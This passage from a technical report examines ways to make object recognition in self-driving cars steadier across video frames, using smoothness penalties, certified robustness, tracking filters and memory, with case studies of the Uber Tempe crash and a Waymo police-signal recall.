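where L₀ is the ordinary task penalty, D measures how much the two outputs differ and α is a weight. The network has to name only the clean picture correctly. For the noisy copy, it just has to give a similar answer.

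Ordinary data augmentation would also train the network to name the noisy copy, and Zheng and colleagues found that this worsened performance. Their network judged which of two pictures was more like a third, and its score was the number of right judgements minus the number of wrong ones. Training with noisy copies lowered the score from 7,312 to 6,300 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), and to 5,065 when it was 0.2. Stability training raised the score slightly, from 7,312 to 7,368.

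On ImageNet photographs, stability training left accuracy on clean pictures almost unchanged, at 77.9% compared with 77.8% without it. It raised accuracy from 75.1% to 75.7% after moderate JPEG compression and from 61.1% to 67.9% after severe compression, although training had used only random noise. On the picture-comparison task, it raised the score for slightly cropped pictures by only about 0.3%, from 7,298 to 7,322. This small gain matters for driving, where shifts and changes at the edge of the view are more common than severe compression.

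These figures measure accuracy on damaged pictures, and accuracy can rise without the labels becoming steadier. More direct evidence comes from 650,000 pictures paired with compressed copies. The share of pairs whose features lay very close together rose from 76% to 86%. The experiments don't include video, so they don't show how much stability training reduces flicker.

The choice of D can also affect confidence. For classification, Zheng and colleagues used

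D = −Σ P(label | x) · log P(label | x′)

which is not zero when the two outputs agree. If a network with two labels gives 0.6 and 0.4 for both copies, D is 0.67, but if it gives 0.9 and 0.1 for both, D is only 0.33. Training can therefore lower this term by making the network more confident, even where the answers already match. That would be unwelcome in a network that is already too confident about unusual scenes.

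*Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) later compared stability training with data augmentation on ImageNet. Stability training did as well or better on specific alterations, improved robustness to a broader range of alterations absent from training, and was less sensitive to the choice of settings. These tests used altered photographs, and stability training may still need a separate test on video, because noise augmentation had not reduced the drop that Shankar and colleagues measured on similar video frames.

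### Allowing for motion and real changes

A penalty that compares pixels in place punishes correct changes of label whenever the camera moves. Many methods correct for this with optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture has moved. *Distilling Temporal Coherence into 2D Networks for Transrectal Ultrasound Prostate Video Segmentation* (2026) describes a typical version for medical video. The software moves the previous frame's prediction along the estimated flow and compares it with the current prediction. It also moves the previous image in the same way and gives each pixel the weight

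M = exp(−|current brightness − moved brightness|)

If the two brightnesses match, M is 1 and the comparison counts in full. If something previously hidden has come into view, they will usually differ and M will be lower. How far M falls depends on the brightness scale. On a scale from 0 to 255, a mismatch of five steps reduces M to 0.007, but on a scale from 0 to 1, even the largest possible mismatch only reduces it to 0.37.

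This correction would work roughly as intended if the lorry emerged from behind a van, because the pixels that showed the van a moment earlier would not match the lorry's. It helps less when a pale lorry appears against a pale sky, since the brightness barely changes. After training, the network can run on single frames, so the flow calculation adds no delay on the road. But *Perceptual Consistency in Video Segmentation* (2021) points out that such a method is still limited by the accuracy of the estimated flow.

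*Unwarping the Lens* (2026), which concerns software that removes glasses from faces in video, describes a penalty based on shifts of a single image, which avoids the need to estimate motion. The software chooses the shift, so the correct movement of the output is known exactly. The penalty lowered two measures of flicker by 4% and 5% without making the restored faces worse. The gains were modest, but they required no paired video for training.

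If the training video has labels, the penalty can leave out places where the right answer changes. *Time2General* (2026), a method for labelling every pixel of a video, penalizes changes in the scores only at pixels whose true label stays the same, much as the video consistency measure in *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* does. Time2General compares frames at several distances in time, with less weight on the longer ones, and discards a fifth of the differences to limit the influence of unreliable pixels, such as those on outlines. When a lorry enters the scene, the network is therefore not penalized for changing its scores at the pixels the lorry newly covers. But if the network first mistakes the lorry for road and then corrects itself, the true label has not changed, so the correction is penalized as much as a new mistake. The task penalty is therefore needed to train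 the network to label both frames correctly.

*Scribble Once, Segment the Sequence* (2026) is about segmenting ultrasound videos of the heart in which a person has marked only one frame. The smoothing penalty applies only to pixels where the network is confident and gives the same label as in the neighbouring frame. This keeps the penalty from smoothing away real movement of the heart, but it also means that the penalty ignores any pixel whose label flips between the two frames, even if the flip was an error.

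### Penalizing changes in the error

A more direct solution is to penalize changes in the error instead of changes in the output. Dave, Patkuri and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting*, tried this in a program that compresses video by dropping parts that hardly change and filling them in afterwards. If x_t is the true frame and x̂_t the reconstructed one, their penalty is

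|(x_t − x_{t−1}) − (x̂_t − x̂_{t−1})|

If the error is e_t = x̂_t − x_t, this equals |e_t − e_{t−1}|. Real movement appears in both brackets, so it cancels out. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) proposes the same principle for software that predicts the next frames of a video.

The table shows all three penalties applied to the lorry, each using squared differences. The true value is 1 when the lorry is in view and 0 otherwise.

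| Confidence in "lorry" | Lorry in view | Change in output | Change in rate of change | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | All five frames | 0.98 | 2.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | Last two frames | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.2, 0.375, 0.55, 0.725, 0.9 | Last two frames | 0.12 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 throughout | Last two frames | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 throughout | All five frames | 0 | 0 | 0 |

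Only the penalty on changes in the error is low when the network recognises an object as it arrives and high when it misses the arrival. It also removes the advantage of a gradual rise in the network's output. But a lorry that is in view throughout and missed in every frame still incurs no penalty, because the error is constant.

In the experiment by Dave and colleagues, the new penalty lowered flicker by 0.7%, from 4.280 to 4.249. This reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, since comparing the same 30 clips with and without the penalty gave p = 0.002. It is very small partly because 71% of the flicker came from a component that the researchers had kept fixed, so training could not reduce it. One measure of image quality fell from 28.27 to 28.11 decibels.

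In video reconstruction, the original video supplies the true value of every pixel in every frame, but for recognition, someone would have to label the frames on both sides of each change. Developers of driving systems might do this for common events, such as a car pulling out of a side road, but they would have few labelled videos of overturned lorries.

### Recent results on video recognition

In the recent work closest to road recognition, Dutson and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes from a video game. They kept the original network fixed, added small modules that blend each layer's values with those from earlier frames, and trained the modules with a weight of 0.4 on smoothness. The share of pixels whose label changed between frames fell from 7.9% to 5.9%. The average overlap between predicted and true regions, a measure of accuracy, rose slightly from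 40.6% to 41.1%.

Objects move across the picture, so some of the remaining changes must be correct, and the proportion of false changes removed is probably larger than the overall drop of a quarter. The researchers don't separate correct changes from false ones. Their guarantee about weights below ½ did not strictly apply, because they used a logarithmic penalty that gave slightly better results. The modules also add memory while the network is running, so the experiment doesn't show how steady training alone would make a network.

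The improvement was much larger on damaged video. When the researchers blacked out random patches of each frame, the original network's labels changed at 45.4% of pixels and its overlap with the true regions was 6.0%. Adding the modules cut the changes to 6.4% and raised the overlap to 40.5%. This comparison favours the modules because only they had trained on the same kind of damage.

A separate experiment on removing noise from video with artificial rain gives a fairer comparison. Retraining the original network on rain, without the modules, produced better pictures than adding the modules and leaving the network unchanged (32.2 decibels compared with 28.6), but its output changed more from frame to frame (70.8 compared with 57.9). Doing both gave the best picture quality, 32.6 decibels, with a frame-to-frame change of 58.3. At least for this task, training on rain seems mainly to improve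 picture quality, and training for smoothness seems mainly to reduce the change between frames.

### Limits on the Lipschitz constant

A smoothness penalty makes a network's outputs steadier on average over its training data, but it guarantees nothing about the next frame. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of each class score to L guarantees that the label stays the same when the input changes by less than m/(2L), where m is the gap between the two highest scores.

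To make this distance large enough to be useful, designers build the limit into the layers. A layer's weighted sums can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most a factor called the spectral norm, which software can calculate or estimate. Dividing the weights by this factor prevents the layer from increasing any distance. ReLU units never increase a distance either, so a chain of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

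The restriction can make the network too insensitive. If each of 50 layers shrinks the difference between two images to 90% of its size, only about 0.5% of it reaches the scores. Designers therefore prefer layers that preserve the size of differences as far as possible, but these layers are harder to train and restrict what the network can learn. Networks with a strict limit have generally been less accurate than ordinary networks on large collections of varied photographs.

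Some of the drawback is unavoidable, because small details sometimes decide the right answer. Suppose two pictures of a distant speed-limit sign differ only in whether the first digit is a 3 or an 8, which alters 20 pixels by 0.5 in each colour. The distance between the pictures is √15, or about 3.9. If L is 1, the network cannot label both correctly with a margin above 3.9, so the guarantee extends at most about 1.9 from each picture. If the sign is further away and the digits differ in only four pixels, by 0.2 in each colour, the distance is 0.69 and the guarantee extends at most 0.35. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the network's confidence, but it would also multiply L by ten, so the guaranteed distance would not change.

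### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee for any classifier, without requiring a limit on its layers. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If a share p of the noisy copies receives that label, and p is more than one half, the winning label cannot change for any alteration smaller than

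R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it, for example 1.28 when p is 0.9. If σ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies are labelled "lorry", the guaranteed distance is 0.32.

The method works because a small change to the image barely alters which noisy copies the network is likely to see, so the vote cannot change abruptly. After a change of size d, the share of votes for "lorry" is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the normal curve below z. With the same numbers, a change of 0.15 can lower the share from 90% to no less than 75%. This directly limits how sharply recognition can change, provided that the system uses the share of votes as its confidence.

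The loss of accuracy comes from the noise. A standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the usual scale of 255, enough to hide faint outlines and small digits. The base network has to recognize objects through this noise, so developers normally train it on noisy pictures. The losses Zheng and colleagues found when they trained with noisy copies came from weaker noise, although their task was different. Less noise preserves more detail but shortens the guaranteed distance in proportion.

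The method also takes time, because the software has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a distance of 0.62 when σ is 0.25. At 21 milliseconds a run, the speed of the transformer that Ercan tested, 1,000 runs one after another would take 21 seconds, while the car in the lorry example has five seconds.

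### Why these guarantees do not cover a new scene

Both guarantees measure change by adding up pixel differences, which is a poor way to tell whether the scene has changed. Even the one-pixel shift of the lorry's roof is a distance of about 8.7. To cover that shift when the winning label gets 90% of the votes, randomized smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of 6.8, nearly seven times the full range from black to white.

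Better training can't fully solve this problem. If moving the speed-limit sign by one pixel changes 60 pixels by 0.5 in each colour, the new picture is a distance of 6.7 from the original. Replacing the 3 with an 8 gives a picture only 3.9 away. A guarantee that covered every change up to 6.7 would also cover the change of digit, so the network would have to read both signs as the same limit. A network can give the same answer when the sign moves and still tell the digits apart, but no guarantee based only on this distance can establish both.

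Turning an object over is a much larger change. If a lorry covers 5,000 pixels and turning it over changes each of them by 0.3 in each colour, the distance between the two pictures is about 37. A guarantee for a picture of the upright lorry falls far short of covering the overturned one. Developers can take the vote over rotated or shifted copies instead of noisy ones, and with some extra work this gives guarantees about rotations or shifts of the whole picture. But rotating or shifting a picture can't reveal a side of the lorry that was facing away from the camera.

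New arrangements raise the same difficulty, since traffic cones in a slanting line across a lane are far in pixel distance from the same cones stacked on a works lorry. A guarantee also applies to the network's label whether or not it is right. If the network labels the overturned lorry "building" by a wide margin, small changes in the picture are guaranteed not to correct the mistake.

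## What do filters and memory gain at run time, and what do they cost?

Software can also steady recognition after the network has run by combining its outputs over several frames. Unlike a smoothness penalty in training, these run-time methods don't change the network, so engineers can add them to almost any detector. Their main drawback is delay, because the software needs more frames before it registers that an object has appeared or gone.

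In the lorry example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 64 metres to stop. If the lorry comes into view at 150 metres, that leaves 86 metres, or 2.9 seconds, for recognition, filtering and the decision to brake.

### Averaging the confidence

The simplest filter is a moving average. If c_t is the network's confidence in frame t, the software calculates

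s_t = (1 − a) · s_{t−1} + a · c_t

and compares s_t with the threshold in place of c_t. The weight a sets how much each new frame counts. Suppose a is 0.1 and the confidence jumps from 0 to 1 when an object appears. After n frames the average is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.47 after six frames and 0.52 after seven. With a threshold of one half, the software accepts the object on the seventh frame. At ten frames a second, that is 0.6 seconds after the first frame, and a car travels 12 metres in that time at 20 metres a second, or 18 metres at the speed in the lorry example.

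In return, the average varies much less than the individual confidences. If the noise in each frame is independent, the standard deviation of the average is √[a/(2 − a)] times that of a single frame, or 23% of it when a is 0.1. Raising a to 0.3 shortens the delay to 0.1 seconds but raises the 23% to 42%.

The delay is longer for an object the network recognizes only weakly. If the average starts at zero and the confidence is a constant 0.53, the average passes 0.5 on the 28th frame, 2.7 seconds after the first, which uses nearly all of the 2.9 seconds.

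Starting the average at the object's first confidence avoids this delay. The flickering lorry from the beginning of the report had confidences of 0.62, 0.41, 0.66, 0.58, 0.37, 0.64, 0.59, 0.44, 0.61 and 0.35. An average that starts at 0.62 stays above 0.55 throughout, so the lorry never disappears. But a one-frame false alarm with a confidence of 0.62 now stays above the threshold for two more frames. The detector also has to output the boxes it would normally discard, because if it deletes everything below 0.5, a confidence of 0.44 enters the average as zero.

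### Separate thresholds for accepting and dropping

A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 does not switch constantly when the room is near 19. Engineers call this hysteresis. A tracker can use it too, for example by accepting an object at a confidence of 0.6 and dropping it only below 0.3. With a single threshold of 0.5, the flickering lorry appears or disappears seven times after the first frame. With the two thresholds, the tracker accepts the lorry in the first frame and keeps it, because the confidence never drops below 0.35.

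Hysteresis adds no delay if the confidence starts above the upper threshold. But the tracker would never accept a lorry whose confidence stayed at 0.53, even though the flickering lorry's confidence has the same average. Lowering the upper threshold would solve this but cause more false alarms, each of which would last until its confidence fell below 0.3.

A single high value is also enough to admit an object. If a patch of wet road has a 2% chance of exceeding 0.6 in each frame, and the frames are independent, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in fifty frames.

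### Several of the last few frames

A tracker can guard against single high values by requiring detections in at least k of the last n frames. If the detector finds an object with probability p in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of meeting the requirement is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i frames out of n. Suppose the detector finds an ordinary object in 90% of frames and reports an object at an empty spot in 5% of frames. A three-of-five rule then confirms the real object 99.1% of the time and the false one 0.12% of the time. The table compares this with other rules and adds an unusual object that the detector finds in only 60% of frames.

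| Detections required | Ordinary object confirmed, % | False alarm confirmed, % | Unusual object confirmed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999 | 22.6 | 99.0 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95 | 2.3 | 91.3 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1 | 0.12 | 68.3 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9 | 0.003 | 33.7 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0 | 0.00003 | 7.8 |

The three-of-five rule hardly affects the ordinary object, but it misses the unusual one almost a third of the time. If the unusual object stays in view for another five frames, the chance of confirming it rises to at least 90%, so the main drawback is a delay of up to half a second. If the detector finds an object in fewer than half of the frames, the rule makes the chance of confirming it in five frames lower than the detection rate per frame. For example, a detection rate of 40% per frame gives a 32% chance of confirmation.

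This rule works well for the flickering lorry. The detector finds the lorry in the first, third and fourth frames, so the tracker confirms it in the fourth. By then the car has travelled nine metres since the first frame. A tracker that needs three detections in a row never confirms the lorry.

All of these figures assume that errors are independent from frame to frame, but real errors tend to cluster. Suppose that half of the 10% of misses for ordinary objects come from objects that the detector never finds, perhaps because of their pose. The detector then finds the other objects in 94.7% of frames, and the three-of-five rule confirms nearly all of them. Overall, though, the rule confirms only 94.9% of objects instead of 99.1%, so it misses six times as many as it would if errors were independent. Likewise, if the 5% false-alarm rate comes from one spot in 20 where a reflection triggers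 the detector in every frame, the rule removes none of the false alarms.

### Updating the odds of an object and its label

Counting detections gives a confidence of 0.51 the same weight as one of 0.99, and it ignores how likely the object was beforehand. Bayes' rule accounts for both, as in the earlier example of a closed lane. After every frame, the software multiplies the odds that the object is present by the strength of the new evidence.

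With the same detector, a detection is 18 times more likely if an object is present (0.9/0.05), and a miss is 9.5 times more likely if the spot is empty (0.95/0.1). If the software starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that something is blocking the lane, two detections raise it to 24%, three to 85% and four to 99%. Three detections and one miss give 38%. Common objects start with a higher probability, so they need fewer frames than rare ones. This is sensible on average but slows recognition of a lorry on its side.

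The same calculation can combine labels from several frames. Suppose tests on ordinary traffic show that the network labels 90% of lorries and 5% of buildings "lorry", and 90% of buildings and 5% of lorries "building". Each "building" label then multiplies the odds of a building by 18, and each "lorry" label divides them by 18. If the network labels the overturned lorry "building" in three frames and "lorry" in one, even starting odds become 324 to 1 for "building", a probability of 99.7%.

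That figure is far too high. The test results came from upright lorries, and the network may call an overturned one "building" much more than 5% of the time. The three frames also show almost the same view, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Engineers can partly correct for this similarity by giving each frame less weight, but the right weight depends on how strongly errors are correlated between frames in scenes the engineers may never have recorded.

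A long run of wrong outputs is also slow to undo. After 20 frames of "building", the network must output "lorry" 20 times to bring the odds back to even, while the car travels 60 metres. Limiting the odds to 1,000 to 1 would let three contrary frames reverse the label, but three wrong frames could then overturn a correct label. The traffic-sign system of Mishra and colleagues had a related problem when it locked labels too early.

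### Keeping an object through missed frames

Trackers normally keep a confirmed object at its predicted position when the detector misses it. *Albireo* calls this a rescue. The software rescues an object at most twice in a row, and only if the object's last real detection had a confidence of at least 0.5. A rescued object appears in the output as a box at the position the Kalman filter predicts. Because no new measurement corrects the filter, its estimate becomes more uncertain with every rescue. A real detection resets the count, and a third consecutive miss deletes the object.

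On 200 dashcam clips with a YOLO detector, the system had an average precision of 0.617 with rescues, compared with 0.572 to 0.578 for three versions without them. But those versions deleted a confirmed object after a single miss, sooner than most trackers do. Running the detector on every frame without memory scored 0.609, so the complete system was only 0.8 percentage points better. With two other detectors, it was between 0.5 and 1.2 points worse than running them on every frame.

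These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of memory, because *Albireo* skips the detector on about a fifth of frames to save energy. Its score therefore combines the gain from rescues with the loss from skipping. On a stricter measure that gives more credit for closely fitting boxes, the same YOLO detector scored 3.7 points lower with *Albireo* than on its own, because predicted boxes are less exact than detected ones.

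At least one object needed a rescue in 48.9% of all frames, or 61% of the frames on which the detector ran. A frame counts even if the detector missed only one object, and most street scenes contain several. Some of the rescued objects had probably gone behind another vehicle, so the 61% doesn't measure how often detections flicker. But a tracker that made no allowance for brief misses would lose objects very often.

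The researchers chose a limit of two rescues after preliminary tests in which allowing five or eight lowered accuracy, because boxes remained after their objects had moved or gone. The dashcam clips have five labelled frames a second, so two rescues cover 0.4 seconds. At ten frames a second they would cover only 0.2 seconds, so the researchers recommend setting the limit as a length of time instead of a number of frames.

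How long a prediction stays useful depends on the object. *Albireo* assumes constant acceleration, which suits most vehicles. It notes that this assumption does not suit a pedestrian who suddenly changes direction. If a person walking at 1.5 metres a second stops while the detector is missing them, a prediction that assumes constant speed is wrong by 0.6 metres after 0.4 seconds and by three metres, nearly the width of a traffic lane, after two seconds.

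The time limit that gives the best average precision may be too short for safety. Average precision penalizes a box in the wrong place, but a car that deletes a pedestrian hidden behind a van may then drive as if nobody were there. It would be safer to replace the exact box with a record that a person is somewhere in a growing area behind the van, although the car would sometimes slow down for someone who had already walked away. *Albireo* makes no safety-critical guarantees.

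### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated-driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the labels that the software gave her and the paths it predicted:

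| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |

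The crash shows what a changing label can do to the software that receives it. It is not an example of flicker in a camera network, because the first label came from radar and the others from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its previous positions (its tracking history) and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded under the previous label.

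After each change of label, the software therefore had only one position and could not calculate a speed, so it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software combined a very short history of her positions with the goal for that label and predicted that she would move along the left lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of its predictions put her in the car's path.

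The pedestrian's movement across the road would have been much easier to recognize from the lost history than from fragments. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the label "vehicle" had lasted only 0.3 seconds, in which a person walking at a typical 1.4 metres a second covers about 40 centimetres. In the 2.7 seconds between the first lidar detection and 2.5 seconds before impact, she would have covered about 3.8 metres, roughly the width of a lane.

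Even with a complete history, the software might not have prevented the crash, because it also assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. It would have had to give more weight to her measured sideways movement than to that assumption. After the crash, Uber changed its software's sensor fusion and path prediction to take tracking history into account.

Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Under those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. Radar had detected the woman 3.5 seconds before braking had to start. Slowing earlier without stopping might also have given her time to cross.

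The software also suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which is also why trackers wait for several detections. At 45 mph, the car travels 20 metres in that second. If the strongest permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually.

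The changing labels were one of many problems. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The board also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's safety culture. It also cited the state's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired.

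The NTSB also found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. It said Uber had not adequately managed the risk from known types of limitations in its software, including the inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. Better track memory would have removed one weakness, but the car would still have lacked an attentive operator and an independent braking system.

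### An officer hidden by traffic

Eight years later, a Waymo car lost a different kind of information, a police officer's signal to stop. On 8 May 2026, it approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which summarizes Waymo's recall filing 26E087000, the car stopped at the line when an officer signalled. Passing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car drove forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

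The car had understood the signal and obeyed it. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, Waymo found that the software did not adequately retain an officer's command while the officer was out of view. Waymo identified no other collision linked to this fault. It started distributing a software update in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times.

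The software needed to keep the officer's command to stop for longer. Averaging and hysteresis would not have prevented this crash, because wavering confidence was not the problem. Recovering a few frames would not have been enough either, since a queue of passing vehicles can hide a person for several seconds. Even a tracker that kept the officer's position for a minute would not have helped if the software had dropped the command, which is a separate piece of information.

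Memory also cannot help with a vehicle that no sensor has detected yet, such as the one the car hit. To handle that case, the software has to treat the area behind a large obstruction as possibly occupied. Obeying the officer's command would have protected the car anyway, because the officer presumably had a fuller view of the junction than the car did.

The school-bus failures in Waymo's December 2025 filing with NHTSA look similar, but the buses may have been in full view, so a lack of memory may not have been the cause.

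Software also needs memory to recognize some instructions. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes how the California Highway Patrol holds back traffic by driving slowly in zigzags across every lane with its lights on. A single frame shows a police car in a lane, but drivers need to see its path over several seconds to know not to pass. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the Waymo car that tried to overtake such a roadblock in November briefly drove onto the shoulder. Neither account establishes whether the car's software had recognized the manoeuvre.

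### What should survive a change of label or a lost view

The two crashes suggest that a system should keep position, motion and standing instructions when a label changes or the view is lost. Uber's software stopped using an object's tracking history when its label changed. A safer design stores positions and speeds with the object and treats the label as a property that may change.

Suppose a network labels the overturned lorry "lorry", "building", "lorry", "building", "lorry" in five consecutive frames. If the tracker matches only boxes with the same label and requires three detections in a row, it confirms neither a lorry nor a building. If it matches boxes by position alone, it confirms an object in the third frame, and the car can brake for a large stationary object in its lane while the label is still uncertain.

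Labels remain useful for prediction because a pedestrian, unlike a parked lorry, can turn suddenly. While the label is in doubt, the software can plan for more than one possibility. In Tempe, it could have predicted one path for a cyclist riding along the left lane and another for a pedestrian walking across the road, and checked both against the measured movement. However, a car that plans for several possibilities will brake more often for dangers that never materialize, and unnecessary hard braking can also cause crashes.

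A standing instruction needs a clear end, or the car may never move. An order to stop could last until an officer gives a new signal, or until the police have left and the traffic lights are working normally. Both events can be hard to recognize. Hogan also asks what a car should do if the person directing traffic is not a police officer. If the software mistakes a pedestrian's wave for an order to stop and keeps following it indefinitely, the car will block the junction. It therefore needs a fallback, such as asking a remote employee for help.

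These kinds of memory also need different time limits. The exact position of a walking person can be badly out of date within a second. The fact that someone walked behind a van may matter for ten seconds, and an officer's order to stop may matter for several minutes. Developers can test whether their software handles these differences by replaying altered recordings of drives. If they change one label, the predicted path should still follow the object's measured movement. If they mask an officer who has ordered the car to stop for several seconds, the car should stay at the line.

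## What helps when the scene itself is unfamiliar?

If a car's detector labels the overturned lorry "building" with a confidence of 0.997 in all fifty frames, steadier recognition would not help, because the output is already steady. The detector needs better training, or the car needs a warning that the image is unfamiliar or a sensor that detects the obstacle without classifying it. The car also needs a safe way to behave while the identification is uncertain.

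### Adding rare scenes to the training set

A larger collection of road pictures contains more rare scenes, but only in proportion to its size. At the earlier rate of one overturned lorry in 100,000 lorry pictures, a company would need 100 million lorry pictures to get 1,000 examples. A simulator can produce 1,000 different views far more cheaply, and it can label them exactly because it placed every object. But someone has to think of the scene first and build or buy the 3D models for it.

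Adding rare scenes also makes them more common in the training set than they really are. Suppose a network has a separate label for overturned lorries, and its developers add 1,000 simulated examples to 100,000 lorry pictures, only one of which shows an overturned lorry. The odds of an overturned lorry in the training set rise by a factor of 1,001, and a well-trained network will tend to raise that label's score by the natural logarithm of this factor, or 6.9. The developers can subtract 6.9 from the score after training to restore the real odds. They may prefer to subtract less, because missing an overturned lorry is worse than reporting one that isn't there.

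Text-to-video models have made rare scenes even easier to produce, since a developer only has to describe them. Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang (2025), in *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether such videos improve recognition on real roads. They used a language model to write prompts that combined a setting, the weather, a manoeuvre by the car and an event such as roadwork cones or a jaywalker. Three generators (Veo 3, Pika and Sora) turned the prompts into five-second clips. Many clips had obvious faults, such as a bicycle that vanished and reappeared under its rider, cars that seemed to melt, or contradictory lane markings.

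The researchers therefore built a filter that scores each clip from 0 to 1, using object detections, tracks, a check of lane discipline and a vision-language model's answers to questions about the clip. A cut-off of 0.2 kept about half of the clips. They then added frames of generated video to two datasets of real driving images, using the same number of generated frames with and without filtering. The first column gives average precision for a transformer detector, and the second gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions for a network that outlines parts of the scene.

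| Training data | Detection on KITTI | Outlining on KITTI-360 |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures only | 42.0 | 60.5 |
| Real pictures and unfiltered video | 39.4 | 60.3 |
| Real pictures and filtered video | 44.5 | 61.4 |

Training on filtered video improved the detector, while unfiltered video made it worse. The differences in the last column are small enough that chance could explain them, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. It also doesn't compare the generated frames with an equal number of extra real ones. Preparing the training data took more work than generating the video, because the researchers annotated the objects in every frame.

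We can't tell from these tests whether the gain would carry over to arrangements that nobody generated, because KITTI and KITTI-360 mostly show ordinary traffic. A suitable test would leave every overturned vehicle out of the generated clips and then measure recognition on real photographs of overturned vehicles. There is reason for doubt, since the gains in the retraining experiment by Alcorn and colleagues barely extended to new objects, although generated video can at least show a different lorry every time.

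The filter may discard the most useful clips. Xiang and colleagues count pedestrians walking in the middle of the road as implausible, and their lane check lowers a clip's score when vehicles cross solid lines or stray from the centre of a lane, both of which happen when traffic steers round an overturned lorry. The filter's scores also agree only weakly with human ratings of quality (rank correlation 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer who wants rare scenes would probably need a filter that rejects impossible physics but accepts clips where vehicles or pedestrians break traffic rules.

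### Scores that flag an unfamiliar image

However wide the training, some scenes will still be new, so engineers also try to detect unfamiliar images while the car is driving. The simplest method uses the confidence itself:

S(x) = max_k p_k

The software treats image x as unfamiliar if S(x) falls below a threshold. A common alternative is the energy score, which uses the scores before softmax:

E(x) = −log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

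A low energy means that at least one label has a high score, so the software treats an image as unfamiliar if its energy is too high. (The general version also divides the scores by a constant, which is 1 here.) The two measures are closely related, since

log S(x) = z_max + E(x)

where z_max is the highest score. Energy therefore keeps the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. For the earlier pairs of 12 and 7 and of −20 and −25, the energies are −12.0 and 20.0, so a threshold on energy can separate them although their confidence is the same.

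Energy only sometimes helps with the overturned lorry. With scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, as in the first lorry example, the confidence is 0.63 and the energy is −2.5, and both may give a warning. With scores of 8, 2 and 1, for a roof that strongly resembles a building, the confidence is 0.997 and the energy is −8.0. If real buildings get similar scores, neither measure gives a warning. Energy can also fail far from the training data, where the highest score in a ReLU network can grow without limit and make a very strange image seem familiar.

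Benchmarks of unexpected road objects usually require a score for every pixel. A common measure is the share of ordinary pixels that the software wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the pixels on unexpected objects. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% means 20,736 wrongly flagged pixels in a frame of 1,920 by 1,080. A clean-up step can remove most of them if they are scattered, but if they lie together they can fill a square 144 pixels wide, which is wider than the 100-pixel lorry in the earlier example.

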